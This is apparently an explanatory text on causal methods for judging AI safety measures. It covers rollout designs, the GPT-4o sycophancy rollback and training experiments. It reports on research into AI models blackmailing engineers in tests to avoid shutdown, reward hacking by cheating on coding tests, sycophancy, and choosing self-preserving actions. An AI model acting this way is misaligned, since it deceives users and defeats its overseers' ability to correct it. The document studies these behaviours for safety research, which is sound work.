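The order of a rollout can invalidate the comparison. If the company gives the prompt first to the customers who have just had the most incidents, their incident rates will probably fall even if the prompt has no effect, because an unusually bad month is partly bad luck. Choosing the order at random takes no extra effort and turns the rollout into a randomised trial. It also eases the ethical problem of withholding a safeguard, since every customer eventually gets it.

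### Before and after a change

Many changes reach everybody at once, which leaves only a comparison over time. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the period before the change, extends it, and asks how far later results depart from it:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × after + b₃ × days since the change

The variable "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "days since the change" stays at 0 until the change. The coefficient b₂ is the immediate jump, and b₃ is the change in slope. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses this model to study a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, tracking daily sentiment and topics around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

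b₂ and b₃ are effects only if the old trend would otherwise have continued and nothing else relevant changed at the same time. The second condition is difficult to meet on the internet. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does not attribute shifts in posting during 2024 and 2025 to ChatGPT. In that period, search engines began answering questions on the results page, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit. They also began showing Reddit threads more prominently, which gave people more reason to visit.

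The AI system may also change without an announcement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025. In August, undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as desirable ones such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two months, so a difference in testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. A company that added a safeguard in September and compared those two months would have credited the safeguard with a change in the model.

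The study of Safety Nudges is also a before-and-after comparison. The extension recorded problems in 45 people's chats for one week without showing them anything, then displayed its warnings for a second week. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of AI's risks, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute changes between the weeks solely to the tool. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the warnings, so they probably gave the warnings more attention than ordinary users would.

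Hiding the warnings from a random half of the participants in the second week would have fixed the first problem but raised a modest ethical one. During the first week, the extension classed 75 replies or exchanges as high-risk without warning anyone, but those users would have had no warnings without the study either.

### Cut-off rules

Companies often apply a safeguard above some threshold. Suppose an agent needs approval for any purchase of $500 or more. Purchases of $490 and $510 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden drop in the error rate at $500 is probably due to approval. Comparing cases just above and below a threshold in this way is called regression discontinuity. It assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that people cannot choose which side a purchase falls on. A cluster of purchases at $499 would suggest that users, or the agent itself, had learned to avoid approval.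 Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold, so it shows little about purchases of $50,000.

The threshold can also be a date. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether the range of concepts in users' conversations with chatbots shrank faster after each new version of GPT. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis showed a faster decline, though only two were statistically significant. Using a date gives the design the same weakness as an interrupted time series, because anything else that changed around that date could have caused the result.

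### Chance influences on who gets a feature

Sometimes the feature itself is confounded, but something close to chance influences who gets it. Suppose half of the company's sessions start when an approver happens to be on duty. Of these, 70% get approval and 1.2% end in an incident. Of the rest, 20% get approval and 1.6% end in an incident. The approver's presence is an instrumental variable, or instrument, and the estimated effect of approval is

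(difference in outcome) / (difference in use of the feature) = (1.2% − 1.6%) / (70% − 20%) = −0.8 percentage points

The division is needed because an approver's presence affects approval in only half of the sessions. The estimate applies to those sessions, which get approval only because someone is on duty. It assumes that an approver's presence never makes approval less likely. With 10,000 sessions in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −1.45 to −0.15, far wider than a trial of the same size would give.

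An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the feature, and nothing else may influence both the instrument and the outcome. If approvers work office hours and customers run their biggest jobs overnight, the second condition fails and the estimate is wrong. Randomising the instrument prevents this. With the randomly assigned default permissions described earlier, dividing the default's correlation with harm by its correlation with autonomy gives autonomy's effect, which is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4 if autonomy drives session length and 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 if length drives autonomy. Gordon and colleagues used the same method in their trials, since only 77% of users in the median test group saw the advertisement.

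Instrumental variables suit safety features that users must opt into. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets ChatGPT alert a person the user has chosen if it detects a serious risk of self-harm. NPR (2026) found that the app did not mention the feature to a new user, and OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving figures. Comparing users who have named a contact with those who haven't would be misleading, because people may sign up after a past crisis or because they have someone they trust. These two reasons would bias the comparison in opposite directions.

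OpenAI could instead invite a random group of users to sign up. Nobody would lose access, and the chatbot could still suggest the feature to anyone clearly in distress. But suppose the invitation raised sign-ups from 2% to 10%, and having a contact halved a risk that affects 1 user in 100. The risk across everyone invited would fall by only 4%, and detecting that would take about 950,000 users per group. The invitation might also prompt some people to seek help without signing up, which would make the feature look more effective than it is.

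### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within a week, in steps that resemble several of these designs. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back before paying users did.

| Date in 2025 | What changed | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
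| 24–25 April | The new model reached users over two days | Users who had it and users still waiting |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery | The new model before and after the change |
| 28–29 April | The old model returned over about 24 hours | Free users and paying users, for part of that time |

Suppose OpenAI had a grader with fixed instructions score a sample of replies every hour. If sycophancy rose during the rollout and fell during the rollback, that would be strong evidence that the update was responsible, because any other cause would have to start and stop on the same days. The fall would be weaker evidence than the rise, because complaints had spread by then and some users may have been deliberately prompting the model to flatter them.

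Comparing free users with paying users, who still had the new model, would help with this problem. Suppose sycophantic replies fell overnight from 12% to 5% among free users and from 11% to 10% among paying users. The difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate holds even though paying users ask for different things, provided both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if free users had also kept the new model. That assumption would fail if annoyed subscribers had switched to another model, leaving behind those who liked the flattery.

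OpenAI changed only the system prompt at that point, so the effect of the change can in principle be isolated. But the comparison is between Sunday's conversations and those from Sunday night and Monday morning, when people use ChatGPT for different things. Replaying the same conversations with each prompt would give a cleaner comparison. If OpenAI kept the new prompt after the rollback, the weeks before and after the episode would also differ in their system prompt, even though both used the old model.

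None of these comparisons can show how much each component of the update contributed to the harm. OpenAI has said the components included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI released and withdrew the components together, so the hourly scores would look the same whether the feedback signal caused all the harm or the whole combination was needed.

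OpenAI could replay conversations through the withdrawn model, with and without the user's stored memories, to measure how much the memories add to its flattery. This would require no new training. The feedback signal and the fresher data affected the model during training, so separating their effects would require training further models without one or the other.

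## Attributing outcomes to training choices

A deployer can test a permission by switching it off and counting the incidents that follow, but testing a training choice means building another model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for each of its main models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest commercial models.

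Most people who want to trace behaviour back to training start with existing models. Few of these are well documented. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and that developers of open models commonly leave out the data mix. Any two models also differ in many ways at once. A developer that changes its data mix may also change the model's size, architecture and safety training in the same release.

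Calendar time is also a confounder. Newer models need much less computing power than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but so might training data, which developers tuned towards the benchmarks over the same years. A regression of scores on architecture would attribute the effects of both changes to architecture. Adjusting for release date helps only if models released around the same time differ in whether they use the new architecture. Another partial remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the benchmark's task before comparing them. König and colleagues point out that the comparison then measures how readily a model adapts rather than what it learned in pretraining.

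### A regression on 92 open models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used this kind of data in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, which catalogued 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were base models. They had been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

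For each benchmark, they trained two predictors with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One predictor used only the number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The other could also use details of the architecture and the data, but they kept a detail only if it reduced the prediction error. The extra details reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for three of the benchmarks.

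| Benchmark | What it tests | Scale alone | With other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | Predicting the last word of a passage | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 2.75 | 2.29 |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues appear to have selected the features by their error on the same 92 models they used for the final comparison. Models from one family also share most of their recipe. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, a decision tree can use an unusual share of code to identify the family and predict its other models well, even if code has no effect. The p-values, which go as low as 10⁻²², don't account for either problem. They come from 50 random splits of the same models, and more splits would lower them further without adding any models.

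Liu and colleagues used SHAP values to see which features mattered, though these values describe the predictor and not the causes of the scores. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their training data tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tasks. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA.

The abstract describes this last result as a negative association between web data and truthfulness, but the feature measured was the share of web-like text in each model's output. Because so few developers publish their data, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and used another language model to sort them into web pages, code, books and so on. For models trained on three open datasets, the share of web-like output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web pages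 in the data, so it is a good proxy there. But a developer who trains on synthetic textbooks will probably get a model that writes fewer web pages. The association could then reflect a benefit from textbooks, or from whatever else changed when textbooks became popular, even if web pages do no harm.

TruthfulQA is also the only one of the twelve benchmarks that comes close to measuring a safety outcome. The others test reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues say they did not focus on safety, and they could not have assessed safety training because they studied base models.

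### Testing the predictions with small models

Liu and colleagues then tested two of their findings with experiments, which few observational studies do. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes of one open dataset, stopping each after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its planned schedule. Each run took about six hours on eight H100 chips, roughly 1/400 of the compute needed for one of Tice and colleagues' models.

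The results for code fit the regression. The loss on HumanEval (a measure of error, so lower is better) fell from 1.533 with 10% code to 1.350 with 20% and 1.331 with both 25% and 30%. The loss on Lambada rose slightly, from 3.406 with 10% code to 3.426 with 25%. The regression also suggested that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone, but the published losses start at 10%, so that figure can't be checked against them.

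The results for web data are much less clear.

| Share of web data | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.86% | 0.2363 |
| 50% | 28.40% | 0.2342 |
| 90% | 28.03% | 0.2462 |

The loss measures how strongly the model prefers the best false answer to the best true one. Accuracy fell as the share of web data rose, as predicted, but the loss was lowest at 50% web data. Liu and colleagues report this exception and conclude that the runs largely validated their predictions. That conclusion seems fair for code but generous for web data. The whole drop in accuracy is about seven of the benchmark's 817 questions, while a score of 28% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 13 questions. With one run for each mix, these results are consistent with web data having a small harmful effect or none.

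The shares in a data mix add up to 100%, so raising the share of web pages lowers the share of something else. In these runs the researchers shrank all the other sources in proportion, so even a clear result would have applied only to that kind of replacement. Replacing only the encyclopedias, or only the code, might have a different effect on truthfulness.

### Five models and a ranking of safety training

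Ninety-two models is a small sample for so many features, but large for safety research. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models with more intensive safety training withhold more medical information from patients than from doctors. It presents each clinical problem twice, once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one case, a patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the patient has ten days of alprazolam left and asks how to taper off it. In the matching case, a psychiatrist asks about such a patient. A scorer rates how much necessary information each answer omits, from 0 to 4. The gap is the score for the answer to the patient minus the score for the answer to the doctor.

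Gringras ranked the models in advance by safety training, using public information, and predicted that the gap would rise with rank. As planned, the test excluded GPT-5.2, which had returned many empty answers to the doctors.

| Model | Rank by safety training (1 = least) | Gap | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 |
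| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 |

The rank correlation depends on d, the difference between a model's two ranks, and n, the number of models:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / 120 = 0.10

Gringras reports that a significant result would have required a correlation above 0.90. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those rankings give a correlation of 0.90 or more: the predicted ranking and the four that swap two adjacent models. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.85, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether safety training widens the gap, narrows it or has no effect on it.

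Asking each model more questions would measure its gap more precisely, but the sample would still be only five models. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 25 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The ranking of the models could also easily change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash scored a separate set of answers, the gap was 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4.

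Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that safety training caused the outcomes, because each model came from a different developer, which also chose the model's size, data and training methods. The ranking of safety training was also a judgement.

### Substitutes for training the model twice

König and colleagues describe what all this research is trying to estimate. The effect of a change a on an outcome y, for a training recipe ψ, is

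τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over the remaining randomness in training. Measuring this directly requires training the full-size model with and without the change. The table lists the main substitutes.

| Substitute | Strongest use | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing existing models | Evidence from full-size models at almost no computing cost | Confounding, and effects that differ between model families |
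| Training small proxy models | A true experiment that researchers can afford to repeat | The effect may change with size or with the rest of the recipe |
| Fine-tuning instead of pretraining | An experiment on the full-size model | Fine-tuning may have a different effect from pretraining |
| Comparing items within one training run | Average effects across thousands of documents or words | Every item changes the same parameters, so training on one affects the others |
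| Influence functions | A shortlist of training examples that may lie behind one output | The approximation breaks down in large neural networks |

Small models can be very good proxies for larger ones. DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. But those models were all trained on similar recipes, and König and colleagues cite several cases where predictions failed once the data mix or other settings changed. Proxies are also useless for studying behaviour that small models can't produce. A model with 460 million parameters can't run a company's email, so researchers can't use it to find out which data would lead a larger model to sabotage the company.

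Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, avoids the problem of size, but its results may not apply to pretraining. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on private data, passing over it several times, and then check how much an attacker can extract. In pretraining, a model is usually trained on each document once and often forgets the early ones, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much pretraining data would leak. The same problem arises when researchers fine-tune a model on stories about hostile AI systems to learn what such stories do in pretraining.

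Designs within a single training run borrow methods from natural experiments. When developers build a model's vocabulary, they give frequent word fragments their own token, down to an arbitrary cut-off. Researchers have used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the effect of having a token, comparing fragments just above and just below the cut-off. Privacy researchers can choose at random which specially written documents enter the training data. These designs are still vulnerable to interference, the same problem as spillovers between sessions in a live trial. Interference is mild for isolated facts, but it would be severe for a trait like honesty, because one set of documents could change it across the whole model.

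Influence functions estimate which training examples produced an output, a question people ask after an incident. The direct test would be to remove an example and retrain. An influence function instead calculates what would happen if the example counted very slightly less, and scales that up to full removal. This is accurate for simple models. For example, if a model predicts the average of 100 scores, the average is 2, and one of the scores is 12, removing that score lowers the average to 1.899, and the approximation gives 1.900. A large neural network has many possible solutions, and retraining may lead to a different one, so scaling up a tiny change can give the wrong answer. An investigator could still use influence functions to choose which examples to leave out of a real retraining experiment.

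### Changing what a model reads about AI

Some researchers have experimentally varied how models are trained and measured the effect on safety outcomes, usually with models much smaller than the largest. Tice and colleagues asked whether models behave worse because their pretraining data contains so much discussion of AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

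The test gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice of two actions, such as designing a successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

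| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to questions they did not cover, while the effect of the documents about bad behaviour was small and limited to the questions they covered. Random guessing would give 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% may be due more to models having little preference either way than to their having learned to misbehave.

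The filtered model gives the best support for the idea that ordinary discussion of AI does harm. But the filter removed general material about AI as well as science fiction with hostile machines, roughly 9% of the pretraining data in all, so the experiment can't show whether the gloomy material was responsible.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When a system prompt instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may discourage a kind of misbehaviour more easily when the model has already been trained on descriptions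 of it.

The researchers could do only one training run of each kind, so their error bars show variation across eight wordings of the questions, not between training runs. Chance differences between runs probably don't explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but they might explain a rise from 45% to 51%.

### Counting training runs

Experiments on later stages of training need less compute because every run can start from the same finished model. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used this saving to repeat each condition four or five times. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated situations, a pattern called emergent misalignment.

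Researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on a version of the task with the loopholes closed. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would frame a colleague for misconduct.

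Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned than models trained without the loopholes. The researchers tested two ways to prevent this. The first was an inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. The second was to train the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message before it learned to cheat without the prompt. These models became more misaligned than those that learned to cheat with neither intervention.

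The five unprotected runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. The test treats each run as one observation because answers from the same run are not independent. Some of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone increased misalignment on an evaluation involving blackmail. The difference remained when that evaluation was excluded (p = 0.016).

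The same approach could separate the effects of two parts of the GPT-4o update, the feedback signal and the fresher data. Each can be present or absent, which gives four combinations. If OpenAI trained each combination twice, starting from the model before the update, it would have eight runs. Suppose that among the four runs with the fresher data, the two with the feedback signal were more sycophantic than the two without it, and that the same was true among the four runs without the fresher data. If the feedback signal had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 36.

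Another team may still get a different result. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts on the models it tested. Their own experiment used one model and one set of problems, so it cannot show which difference between the two studies explains the different results.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets to see which would stop this. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, where the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

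| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | Not given | 19% |

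The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate was nearly as high as with no added data, so the subject of the conversations had little effect by itself. The comparison between the advice data and the test-like scenarios is less clean because the datasets differ not only in whether the user or the AI faces the dilemma, but also in how Anthropic produced the prompts and responses.

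Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated audit to check whether the improvement extended beyond these tests. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in the audit. A developer that looked only at the tests would have concluded that this training had made the model safer, when it had mainly made the problem harder to detect.

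They also asked why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. Safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They conclude that the gap was largely responsible. Their experiments show that filling it would have prevented most of the behaviour, which meets the "but for" test. The experiments don't rule out that training for other abilities contributed, and it may have been necessary too. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in their baseline model, but those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness. A better test would repeat the training for other abilities with and without the suspected environments.

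### Whether effects carry over

The effect of one training choice can depend on another, just as the effect of broad permissions can depend on the system prompt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. It would be a mistake to attribute those values to either the fine-tuning or the documents alone.

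*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily later training can cancel such an effect. Its models assigned ships to trade routes, guided either by a charter of egalitarian rules or by profit. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

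The documents were also only partly effective for rules that the examples left out. The researchers fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

In both this study and Jose and Stastny's, the model's stated beliefs were a misleading guide to its behaviour. The ship dispatcher still endorsed the charter about as often as before, even though it now chose profit. The model in the reward-hacking experiment approved of cheating as compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning, but learning to cheat still made it broadly misaligned. To find out whether a training choice worked, a developer has to test what the model does, preferably after all later training stages.

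The evidence on longer-lasting effects is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, OpenAI's follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found improvements in tests that resembled the documents, but these disappeared in more realistic tests or after the model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of them targeted blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which is a gentler test than training for other abilities.

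Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report the broadest carry-over in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded OpenAI's models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas they had not used for training. These results could mean that models generalise better from practising good behaviour than from reading about it. But the studies also used different models, amounts of data and tests, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing models from different developers. A single experiment that varied practice and reading independently, with several runs of each combination, would test this better.
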